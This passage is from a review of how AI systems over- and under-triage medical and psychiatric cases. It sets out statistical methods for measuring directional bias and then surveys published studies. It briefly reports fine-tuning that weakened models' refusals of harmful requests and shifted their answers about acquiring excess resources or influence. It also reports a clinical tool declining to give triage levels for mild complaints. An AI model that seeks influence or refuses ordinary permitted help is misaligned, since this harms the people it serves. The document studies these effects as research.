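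Kishore demonstrates the same problem in simulated ratings, where the true components are known. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed at about 0.93, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable. Repeating the run five times raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. A small test also measured differences between models poorly. With three models, the estimated variance of the model term was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

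Two systems with the same average score can vary for very different reasons. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On one, which used simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, which tested logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. The guidance also distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. For a triage system, many runs on 100 chosen cases can establish the average error on those cases very precisely but leave considerable doubt about the average error on the next 100 patients.

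### Cumulative-link models and the placement of thresholds

Averaging signed errors treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from "urgent" to "emergency" may be much larger than the step from "routine" to "within a week". A cumulative-link model avoids this assumption for the ratings. It supposes that the system places each case on a continuous scale of urgency, and that boundaries divide the scale into levels. In a simple version, the chance that a case with reference level x gets a rating of k or lower is

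Pr(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[βx − τₖ])

Here τₖ is the boundary between level k and the level above it. Lower boundaries mean higher ratings for every case. The slope β measures how closely the ratings follow the labels, and when it is steeper, the ratings distinguish the levels better.

A hypothetical system uses a four-level scale and has a slope of 2. Its boundaries are at 3, 5 and 7, each halfway between its average placements for neighbouring levels. Either of two changes would make it catch more emergencies.

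| System | Emergencies (level 4) rated 4 | Level 3 cases rated 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 27% |
| All boundaries lowered by 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Slope doubled, boundaries still halfway | 88% | 12% |

An evaluator who looked only at emergencies could not tell the last two systems apart. Fitting the model to ratings at all levels distinguishes them, because lower boundaries raise the ratings of milder cases, while a steeper slope makes those ratings more accurate. When several systems rate the same cases, the evaluator can first fit a model in which they share boundaries and slope, then give each system its own boundaries, then its own slope, and check how much each change improves the fit. In the psychiatric test, separate boundaries improved the fit greatly and separate slopes barely did, which suggests that the chatbots differed mainly in where they placed the boundaries.

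A flat slope in the fitted model can come from a poor understanding of the cases or from random variation between runs, so the evaluator still needs repeated runs to tell these apart. The fit also cannot show whether low boundaries come from overestimating urgency or from a preference for safety, which is the identification problem described in the previous section.

### Comparing a model before and after training

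Tests of finished chatbots cannot show which stage of training produced a bias. To test whether a particular kind of training shifts judgments, the evaluator compares the same model before and after that training, on the same cases and with the same settings. For each case, the paired difference is

d = average rating after training − average rating before training

and the average of d over the cases is the estimated shift.

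The reference label cancels out when measuring a shift, because (after − label) − (before − label) = after − before. An evaluator can therefore detect a shift toward alarm without knowing the right answer to any case, and wrong labels cannot create one. Labels are needed only to judge whether the shift was an improvement. A rise of 0.3 levels would reduce the bias of a model that started 0.4 levels too low, but would introduce bias in a model that started with none.

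Pairing also removes much of the variation that comes from some cases being harder than others. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models must typically differ by about 11 percentage points for a statistically significant result if the analysis ignores which questions each got right (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

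A change in a model after training may not come from the feature of the training being tested, because any further training may change a model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's by 31 points when its step-by-step reasoning was off. Comparing models with their original versions would have mixed this effect with the effect of harmful advice, so Kaplan compared each model with a copy given the same amount of training on correct advice. A test of caution training needs a similar control, such as a copy trained on equally long answers that are no more cautious than the model's own.

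Kaplan also ran a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. Across 40 versions of the models, the 95% interval for one set of questions excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. Evaluators of risk ratings could run the same test before interpreting any shift.

The two versions must be tested with the same settings, and testing one setting may not be enough. When harmful advice made up 75% of the training set, the Qwen model's answers to questions about acquiring more resources or influence than its task needed hardly changed with reasoning on. With reasoning off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 points below that of the control. A model's default setting can therefore hide a large effect of training. However, the training sets were deliberately harmful, and the experiment does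 not show that caution training would behave in the same way.

### Standard errors, cases and runs

How small a shift can such a test detect? Call the standard deviation of the true paired difference from case to case s_cm, and the standard deviation of the paired difference from run to run s_e. With C independent cases and R runs of each, the standard error of the average shift is

√(s_cm² / C + s_e² / (C × R))

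Suppose s_cm is 0.6 levels and s_e is 0.4. With 100 cases and five runs, the standard error is √(0.0036 + 0.00032), or about 0.063. The last column below is 2.8 times the standard error, which is the smallest true shift that a conventional test would detect 80% of the time.

| Cases | Runs per case | Ratings of each version | Standard error | Detectable shift (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.072 | 0.20 |
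| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.063 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.060 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.032 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.031 | 0.09 |

Going from five runs to 50 takes ten times as many ratings and adds almost no precision, because extra runs shrink only the second term under the root, while extra cases shrink both terms. If the total number of ratings N = C × R is fixed, the formula becomes √((R × s_cm² + s_e²) / N), which is always smallest with one run per case.

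New cases may cost more than new runs, however, especially if clinicians have to write them. Repeated runs are then worthwhile if run-to-run noise is large, as it often is in tests with right and wrong answers. Wang found that this noise usually exceeded the variation between questions in comparisons of two models on the same test. In one comparison of two models during training, on a set of programming problems, the noise was about six times as large in standard-error terms. If s_e is six times s_cm, averaging 36 runs cuts the standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and the psychiatric chatbots varied far less from run to run, so a small pilot is the safest way to choose between adding cases and adding runs.

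An evaluator can remove run-to-run noise altogether if the model gives its rating as a single character and the evaluator can see the probability of each possible character. The expected rating is then the sum of the possible ratings, each weighted by its probability. Miller recommends this method for tests that do not need step-by-step reasoning. In the example, it gives a standard error of 0.060, the same as an unlimited number of runs would give.

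C must be the number of independent cases. Sixteen versions of one patient description that differ only in race, sex and a few details are closer to one case than to sixteen. Several paraphrases of the same question are also closer to one case than to several. Kaplan wrote each question in six ways but treated the question as the unit of analysis, and found that the similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

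The formula also applies only to the two versions of the model being compared. Repeating the training from a different random starting point would produce a somewhat different model, and the standard error does not include that variation. Kaplan repeated some of the training runs and got similar results each time. To support a claim about caution training in general, researchers would need to do such repeats, ideally with several models.

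A shift may exist even if a test finds no significant one. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, to show how large a missed effect could be. In the invented example with 100 cases and five runs, an estimated shift of 0.02 levels would have a 90% interval from −0.08 to +0.12. This would rule out a shift of half a level in either direction, but not a shift of a tenth of a level toward alarm.

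### Errors at the ends of the scale

If an evaluator looks only at emergencies, a system with no bias toward reassurance can appear to have one, because ratings cannot go above the top level. For example, a system might start from the correct level, add a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8 levels, and round to the nearest level on a four-level scale. It would underrate an emergency whenever the error was below −0.5, so a report on emergencies alone would show about 27% under-triage and no over-triage.

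Ratings of the middle levels help distinguish a directional shift from noise. This system rates about 27% of level 2 cases too high and 27% too low. If its developer shifted every judgment up by half a level, under-triage of emergencies would fall to 11%, but the system would overrate half of the level 2 cases. Halving the noise would reduce both under-triage of emergencies and overrating of level 2 cases to 11%.

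Before-and-after comparisons also miss shifts at the ends of the scale. A model that already rates a case as an emergency cannot rate it higher after caution training. In Kaplan's experiment, an automated grader scored answers from 1 to 7. With reasoning on, 97% of answers from the control version of Qwen already had the top score, which left almost no room to measure an improvement. Cases near the middle of the scale are the most useful for detecting a shift in either direction. A cumulative-link model also helps, because its underlying scale has no ends, but it cannot recover information from cases that get the top rating every time.

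### The mix of cases

As with compression, the average error depends on the mix of cases. With the same random errors and no shift, the system above rates routine cases 0.30 levels too high on average and emergencies 0.30 levels too low, while the two middle levels are off by only 0.03. On a test with 60% routine cases, 20% at level 2 and 10% at each of the two highest levels, its average error is +0.15. Reversing those proportions gives −0.15. Two research groups could therefore test this system, calculate correctly and still disagree about whether it tends to rate cases too high or too low.

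An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the error at each level and then weighting the errors to match a stated population. If wₖ is the share of patients at level k and bₖ is the average error there, the expected bias in that population is the sum of wₖ × bₖ. The same test results can then be used to estimate the bias for a general chatbot, where most users have mild complaints, and for an emergency department. The weighting corrects only for differences in the share of patients at each level. If the test's emergencies are all textbook strokes and the hospital's are mostly vague abdominal pain, the error measured at the top level will not apply to the hospital either.

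### Expert labels and recorded outcomes

A reference label can come from experts who read the case or from a record of what later happened. Experts can judge whether a recommendation was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. But their labels also depend on how much risk they think justifies acting. If clinicians send patients to hospital at a 3% risk and a chatbot does so at 9%, the chatbot will appear to under-triage even if its risk estimates are perfect.

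The choice of experts can change the result. In the psychiatric test, on the cases where clinicians largely agreed, over-triage was 36.1% measured against the labels the researchers specified in advance and 23.1% measured against the clinicians' consensus.

Random mistakes in labels affect the overall average less, but they distort the results at each level. Suppose one in five cases labelled as emergencies is really only urgent. A perfect system would rate those cases one level below their labels, so it would appear to under-triage 20% of emergencies. At the bottom of the scale, the same kind of mistake makes a perfect system appear to over-triage. Noisy labels can therefore make an accurate system's ratings look compressed toward the middle of the scale.

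Recorded outcomes do not depend on an expert's opinion, but a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a single estimate was right. Most people with an 8% risk of a heart attack will not have one, so an estimate of 8% may be right even if no heart attack follows. Outcomes are more informative in groups. If the true risk is 8%, the observed rate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points among 100 people and 0.9 among 1,000.

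Treatment can also make an accurate risk estimate look too high, because people act on the risk before anyone records the outcome. Suppose 100 patients would each have a 30% risk of serious harm without treatment. Doctors recognise the danger in 80 of them and give a treatment that reduces their risk to 10%. About 8 of the treated patients and 6 of the others come to harm, for a recorded rate of 14%. A system that correctly estimated each patient's untreated risk at 30% would seem to overstate it by 16 points, and the gap would be larger if treatment prevented more harm.

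Looking only at untreated patients does not solve this, since doctors usually leave people untreated because they seem less ill. Doctors also find more disease in patients they admit and test, which can distort the record. An outcome is most useful when the evaluator asks the system to predict a precisely defined result, such as harm under usual care. Comparing the outcome with an expert label can still be informative, because an apparent overstatement of risk could reflect either expert caution or successful treatment.

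Institutional decisions are even weaker outcomes to measure against. In *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, Ng, Reese and Zeneli (2025) asked two models to decide each of 40 US Supreme Court cases 20 times. The models almost never changed their answers but matched the court's decisions only 45–48% of the time. The researchers point out that the court's own rulings were often split and may reflect noise or political considerations, so part of the disagreement may not be the models' error.

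### Biased graders

Evaluators often use another language model or an automated classifier to score a chatbot's prose replies, and this grader adds its own bias and noise. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, used an automated classifier of positive and negative tone to analyse 12,933 chatbot answers about brands in eight languages. The classifier scored 36% of the English answers as negative but fewer than 1% of the rest. English was also the only one of the eight languages in the classifier's documented training for this task. The scores alone cannot show whether chatbots are harsher in English or the classifier detects negative tone only in English.

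Random errors in the text can also make a grader's judgments lean in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named workers lacked stamina, and asked each model whether the answer supported one of the two people or neither. They then added typing errors to about three words in ten, without changing the content, and asked again. They counted how often a verdict changed from neutral to taking a side, which they treat as finding bias, and how often one changed the other way.

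| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama had originally judged 55% of the answers neutral, so it had slightly more chances to move away from neutral than toward it, but this cannot explain a ratio of 120 to 1. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole answer to call it neutral, while a fragment that is still readable can be enough to suggest a side. The small difference for GPT-5.4 is consistent with chance, so the effect seems to depend on how easily a judge is confused. The study did not establish which of the original verdicts were correct, or whether the new ones followed the stereotype. It measures whether verdicts change more in one direction than the other when artificial typing errors are added to model-written answers.

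If a grader scores every answer half a level too high, the error cancels in a paired comparison, because the evaluator subtracts the scores before training from the scores after it. A bias does not cancel if it depends on a feature of the answers that training changes. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into simulated ratings, and the usual checks of consistency and agreement with human raters did not reveal it. Caution training could easily lengthen answers by adding warnings and qualifications. If the grader prefers longer answers, part of the measured shift in judgment would then be due to length. To check for this, an evaluator can have people rate a sample of answers from both versions of the model without knowing which version wrote each one, and test whether the gap between the grader's scores and theirs grows with length.

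## Which way AI systems err in medical and psychiatric triage

AI systems overstate the urgency of a medical problem more often than they understate it, but some products and smaller models regularly tell people with real emergencies to see a doctor in a day or two. Triage is useful for studying directional bias because its levels run in order from self-care to emergency, so every error either overstates or understates urgency.

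### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric cases

The clearest evidence of a bias toward alarm comes from the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a danger, such as depression in a parent caring for young children. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote one case at each of four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24–48 hours, and immediate emergency assessment. A psychiatrist checked all 112 cases. For each of the 15 chatbots tested, Claude Opus 4.6 turned every case into a new long message from the patient or a relative, and the chatbot chose one of the four levels.

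| Intended level | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Average error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46% | 54% | not possible | +0.57 |
| Within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% | +0.86 |
| Within 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% | +0.48 |
| Emergency | 94% | not possible | 6% | −0.06 |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by one level. Of their 786 errors across all levels, 763 were toward more urgent care. The mean signed error was +0.47 levels, and every chatbot's was positive, from +0.27 for Grok-4 to +0.65 for GPT-5.4.

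Part of this imbalance arises because routine is the lowest level, so a chatbot cannot underrate a routine case. The two middle levels are a fairer test because random errors there would go in both directions. Of the chatbots' 839 answers to these cases, 537 overrated the urgency and none underrated it. The average error would also have stayed positive with quite different mixes of cases. If 60% of the cases had been routine, 10% emergencies and 15% at each of the middle levels, it would have been about +0.54. Swapping the routine and emergency shares would have lowered it to about +0.22.

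The high agreement between runs (an intraclass correlation of 0.971) supports the same conclusion. The 13 chatbots still available for repeats gave the same answer all three times in 91% of cases. Taking the majority of the three answers should remove much of any run-to-run noise, but it raised accuracy only from 50.6% to 51.7%, so nearly all of the error was stable across runs.

However, the researchers used a low temperature of 0.2, which can hide noise and shift the average (see the previous section). At higher temperatures, chatbots would probably vary more between runs and perhaps show a somewhat different bias.

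The size of the bias depends on who decides the right answer. Fifty clinicians rated the cases independently, and at least three quarters of the raters agreed on a single level for 62 of them. Measured against these ratings, the chatbots made 214 errors toward urgency and 37 away from it. The imbalance is still strong, but weaker than against the intended levels, because the clinicians' ratings were more cautious than those levels. The clinicians agreed clearly on 11 of the cases that GPT-5.4 had written as "within a week", and they moved five of these up to "within 24–48 hours". Emergency under-triage was also higher when measured against the clinicians' ratings, at 8.1%.

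On average, a chatbot agreed with a clinician 58.2% of the time, while two clinicians agreed with each other 63.1% of the time, and the confidence intervals overlap. Few of the clinicians may have been specialists. Only one had psychiatry recorded as a specialty, and the specialty of 38 was unknown or nonspecific.

Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick made 14 of the 23 emergency errors. The seven chatbots that missed no emergencies had average errors between +0.44 and +0.65, while the other eight were between +0.27 and +0.52. Chatbots that caught more emergencies therefore tended to overrate other cases more, as one would expect if they differed mainly in their thresholds. The relationship is loose, however, since Grok-4 had a smaller upward bias than Qwen3 but missed one emergency, while Qwen3 missed eight.

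Newer models were not consistently less biased. Google's average error fell from +0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to +0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic's rose from +0.35 with Claude Sonnet 4 to +0.44 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found large errors in both directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They varied each of these 60 cases in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding an obstacle to getting care. Three physicians set the correct triage levels from published guidelines and agreed almost perfectly. They judged that half the cases had one correct level and the other half had two acceptable adjacent levels.

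On the cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65% of the people who could have stayed at home and under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It did better at the two levels in between. Compression toward the middle of the scale would produce this pattern. The errors could affect many people, since OpenAI reported within weeks of the launch that about 40 million people a day were using the tool for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

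The 52% figure comes from four written emergencies that covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%), and the 52% is the average of these two rates. A referee made a similar point in the study's peer review file, arguing that 960 responses do not amount to 960 separate tests if the variations hardly change the output.

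After the referees' first comments, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original results would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The combined figure is rough because the second test took place more than two weeks after the first, possibly on an updated version of the product, but it shows how much the rate depends on which emergencies are tested.

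In the asthma case, the product identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level in its explanations as an early sign of failing breathing, but then gave reasons not to worry, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In 20 of the 23 missed emergencies in the psychiatric test, the chatbot described how badly the person was deteriorating or how much danger there was, but chose the lower triage level anyway, often because there was no suicidal intent, violence or other standard sign of an emergency. In both studies, the systems seem to have relied too much on familiar warning signs and too little on a patient's overall decline.

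The over-triage result also comes from only four scenarios. ChatGPT Health over-triaged people who could stay at home in 61 of 64 responses when it had only their symptoms, and in 22 of 64 when it also had test results or other findings. Most people asking a chatbot for advice at home have no test results, so the first figure is probably closer to ordinary use. The additional findings did not reduce under-triage of emergencies, which occurred in 18 of 32 responses with them and 15 of 32 without them, a difference well within chance.

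ChatGPT Health made more upward errors than downward ones in this test, despite its reputation for missing emergencies. It was wrong in about 162 of the 480 responses to cases with a single right answer. At least 83 of those errors were upward, though the test had twice as many home cases as emergencies. On the cases with two acceptable levels, only 3 of 480 responses were below the lower one.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same cases to OpenEvidence, a system for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies and over-triaged 68.0% of the home cases. It under-triaged a quarter of the emergencies when given only symptoms, but none when also given test results and other findings. The added information also reduced its over-triage of home cases from 78.7% to 57.8%.

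OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 responses, all of them to symptom-only descriptions of milder problems. Jia and colleagues counted these refusals as a separate category. A refusal denies someone with a minor complaint the reassurance that a correct answer would have given, though it is not over-triage.

ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence had almost the same error rate on mild cases but very different error rates on emergencies. If OpenEvidence were just more cautious at every level, its over-triage rate should have been clearly higher too, unless it also ranked the cases better. Different priorities may explain part of the gap, as suggested earlier in the discussion of ChatGPT Health's threshold. But the emergency figures cover only two illnesses, so better performance on severe asthma alone could account for most of the gap.

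### Patients in two emergency departments

Hospital records are often incomplete, whereas written cases usually contain all the important facts. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Twenty-five emergency physicians had assigned each patient one of five levels on arrival, using the Emergency Severity Index. Level 1 is the most urgent, so the table reverses the published signs to make a positive bias mean too much urgency, as elsewhere. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, penalises large disagreements more heavily, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

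| Model | Average error (levels) | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant | +0.15 | 40% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +0.22 | 59% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | +0.26 | 40% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.38 | 44% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.46 | 48% | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3 | +0.67 | 37% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | +0.74 | 34% | 0.26 |

All seven models overstated urgency on average, so the bias in the psychiatric test is not just a product of AI-written cases. But GPT-5 Instant, the model with the smallest bias, also agreed least with the physicians. It was wrong about 60% of the time, so many of its upward and downward errors must have cancelled out. Gemini 2.5 had more than twice as much bias as GPT-5 Instant but agreed with the physicians much more.

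The models also judged whether each patient needed hospital admission, and they erred in different directions. Qwen and DeepSeek recommended unnecessary admissions three to five times as often as they missed necessary ones. GPT-5 Thinking missed necessary admissions more often than it recommended unnecessary ones, and GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians admitted. Both GPT-5 versions rated patients as too urgent on average but recommended admission too rarely, so a model's directional bias can change with the question even when the patients are the same.

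Some of the upward bias may come from information the models lacked. The physicians met the patients, while the models had only each patient's age, recorded symptoms and, for most patients, vital signs. Staff sometimes left out the vital signs of people who were clearly not very ill. A physician could see that such a patient looked well, but a model given a short note about chest pain could not. The physicians may also have been wrong in some cases. Nedos and colleagues did not follow patients after their visit, so their study cannot show which disagreements were the models' mistakes.

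A second hospital study found much more noise. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared the models with nurses' triage decisions for 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German emergency department. Agreement (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only the set-up that took the model through the triage procedure step by step reached substantial agreement, and its score was close to that reported between human raters. In 23% of cases, repeated answers varied substantially.

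Kappa treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, so it cannot show whether the German errors were mostly upward or downward. The 23% is higher than in the psychiatric test, where the three runs differed in only 9% of cases. Real triage notes are often brief and ambiguous, and the low temperature in the psychiatric test would have reduced some variation. Run-to-run noise may therefore be a larger problem in hospitals than the tests with complete written cases suggest.

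### Opposite biases on the same cases in Nigeria

Differences between studies could come from differences in cases, labels or instructions. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) kept all three the same in *IyawoBench v2.0* and still found models with opposite biases. Their test has 200 invented patients with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 visits to primary health centres in Nigeria. For each patient, the model chose between treatment at the centre, same-day referral and immediate referral. The correct answers followed international and Nigerian treatment guidelines.

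| Model | Emergencies rated too low (of 100) | Same-day cases too high (of 60) | Same-day cases too low (of 60) | Treat-here cases too high (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 51 | 4 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 34 | 21 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 0 | 29 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B have clear biases in opposite directions. From these counts, Claude's average error was between +0.3 and +0.4 levels, and Llama 3.1 8B's was about −0.5. The larger Llama model had a slight upward bias. It caught every emergency and had the highest accuracy of the three (68%), but it was wrong on 55 of the 60 same-day cases, with errors in both directions.

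An earlier version of the test counted an emergency as safely handled if the model referred the patient, even if not immediately. By that measure, all three models scored 100%. It didn't count the small model's 77 errors because each was only one level too low. An error of one level can still delay care by hours, which can be fatal for a patient with meningitis or sepsis.

Both researchers work for Iyawo Health, which runs a clinical AI service in Nigeria. The test covers only illnesses with fever, and half of its cases are emergencies, a far larger share than a health centre would normally see. With a more typical mix of cases, the small model's average error would be closer to zero, and Claude's upward bias would probably be larger.

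### Comparisons with physicians

Most triage studies cannot measure human error, because they treat the clinicians' judgment as the correct answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored ten physicians and five models on the same task. The cases came from four sources, including patients' posts on Reddit and questions from US medical licensing exams. For each case, the physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should see a clinician, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other resource. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians.

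Individual physicians matched the physician majority 90.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-4o and 74% to 90% for the other models. The comparison somewhat favours the physicians because each physician's own answer counted toward the majority.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording the cases often widened the gap. However, on some reworded cases, Qwen2.5-32B recommended less unnecessary care than several of the other models but made more of the harmful errors. DeepSeek-R1-32B often made many errors of both kinds. All five models are well behind current ones, so the study is better evidence of how general the tendency has been than of how strong it is now.

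In a test of newer models, missed emergencies and unnecessary emergency referrals were both rare and almost equally common. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, gave six models 50 cases in Chinese, three times each, in August 2026. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. Two urologists judged that half of the cases needed immediate emergency care. The models missed the emergency in 6 of 450 responses to these cases, and wrongly sent the patient to the emergency department in 5 of 450 responses to the others. Claude made five of the six misses and no unnecessary referrals, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed no emergencies but made three of the five unnecessary referrals.

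The models had more trouble distinguishing patients who needed an outpatient appointment from those who could stay at home. Depending on the model, they recommended too much care for 12–48% of the home cases. They also misjudged 12–21% of the outpatient cases, nearly always by recommending home observation. Each model gave the same recommendation in all three runs for 78–96% of the cases, although Cai and colleagues tested the web versions at their default settings.

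This task was easier than general triage because urological emergencies, such as a twisted testicle or an inability to pass urine, have distinctive symptoms, and the test had only three levels. Cai and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Franc and colleagues, who asked 10,980 questions about 61 general emergency cases and found 38.7% over-triage and 13.7% under-triage. Better models may explain some of the difference, but the easier task probably does too.

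### Triage tools already in use

The triage systems studied with patients in everyday primary care are much simpler than chatbots. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies of AI triage with real patients and found four. All the tools followed fixed rules or decision trees. No study of a system based on machine learning or a language model met the criteria.

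The direction of error varied between these tools. Among 877 patients, a Finnish web symptom checker gave more urgent advice than a nurse in 255 cases and less urgent advice in 151. A Dutch phone app disagreed with telephone nurses in 24 of 126 cases, advising too little care in 14 and too much in 10, a nearly even split.

In the Canadian study, the tool over-triaged 76 of 281 emergency department patients and under-triaged 9 of all 581 patients, or 2%. The researchers counted under-triage only if it could have caused harm, but counted over-triage whether or not it could have. Defining under-triage more strictly makes a tool look more biased toward caution than it is.

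The American study compared a COVID-19 tool's advice with what patients then did. Two of the 16 people who went to an emergency department within 48 hours had not received emergency advice, and 53% of those who did receive it did not go. The 53% could mean that the tool exaggerated the danger or that people ignored good advice. Going to hospital is a poor reference label because it partly measures whether people follow advice.

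### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Cases | Reference label | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 112 written psychiatric cases, 15 chatbots | intended level, checked by a psychiatrist | upward | +0.47 levels; 763 errors up, 23 down |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 60 written medical cases, ChatGPT Health | three physicians using guidelines | toward the middle | 65% of home cases too high, 52% of emergencies too low |
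| Jia and colleagues | the same 60 cases, OpenEvidence | the same | mostly upward | 68% of home cases too high, 12.5% of emergencies too low |
| Nedos and colleagues | 39,375 hospital patients, 7 models | physicians on duty | upward for urgency, mixed for admission | +0.15 to +0.74 levels |
| Benning and colleagues | 16,107 hospital patients, 16 models | triage nurses | not measured by kappa | kappa 0.18 to 0.75; 23% of cases varied substantially |
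| Gabriel and Olawuyi | 200 written fever cases, 3 models | treatment guidelines | depends on the model | about +0.4 to −0.5 levels |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | written cases from four sources, 5 models | majority of three physicians | mostly upward | more unnecessary care than physicians |
| Cai and colleagues | 50 written urology cases, 6 models | two urologists | balanced for emergencies | 6 missed, 5 sent unnecessarily, in 900 responses |
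| Alamoudi and colleagues | real patients, 4 rule-based tools | nurses, physicians or later hospital visits | varies by tool | 8–29% too high, 2–17% too low |

The studies agree more about mild cases than about emergencies. Nearly every language model recommended too much care for a sizeable share of people with minor problems, with the small Llama model in the Nigerian test as the main exception. But a model can only err upward on cases at the lowest level, so the evidence for a real upward bias comes mainly from the middle of the scale, where it was very strong in the psychiatric test and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Nigerian one. The averages from Thessaloniki also support it, though they combine patients at all levels.

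Much of the disagreement between studies about emergencies comes from the choice of cases. ChatGPT Health caught every stroke but under-triaged 88% of the asthma attacks, so its overall rate depends on the mix of cases in the test. The urology cases were mostly easy to recognise, and the models missed very few. Published rates of missed emergencies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies report how many of their emergencies were typical.

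The Nigerian test shows most directly that the choice of model also matters. A small model may not know enough to recognise that a patient is in danger, or it may set its threshold for an emergency too high. Either could explain the 77 downgraded emergencies, and Gabriel and Olawuyi did not collect probabilities that could distinguish the two. The surrounding product can matter too. In the chest pain study described in the first section, GPT-5.5 on its own chose too high a level of care, while two set-ups that consulted guidelines or medical literature tended to choose too low a level.

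The choice of reference label affects the size of the measured bias more often than its direction. The clinicians in the psychiatric test preferred more urgent care than the intended levels, which made the chatbots look less alarmist. Physicians in Thessaloniki had seen their patients, which probably made the models look more alarmist. Researchers disagree about whether the question format caused ChatGPT Health's errors, but reassuring remarks from a patient's family did change some of its answers. Part of the difference between these studies may therefore come from how the questions were presented.

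## How question format and patient framing change the direction of error

A directional bias measured with one prompt may come partly from that prompt. A model can understate the urgency of an asthma attack when it has to answer with a multiple-choice letter, but tell the same patient to go to hospital when it can answer in sentences. A remark from the patient's friend or the patient's own theory of the illness can also change which way a model errs.

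### The dispute over forced answers

ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies in its main test, and critics have asked how much of that result came from the prompt. The prompt required it to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first. In the peer review file of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a referee objected that real patients do not write this way and that a model might hedge more in an open answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format makes answers easy to classify consistently, but conceded that it might change how much a model hedges. They also argued that real messages are less complete than their cases, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better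 with real patients.

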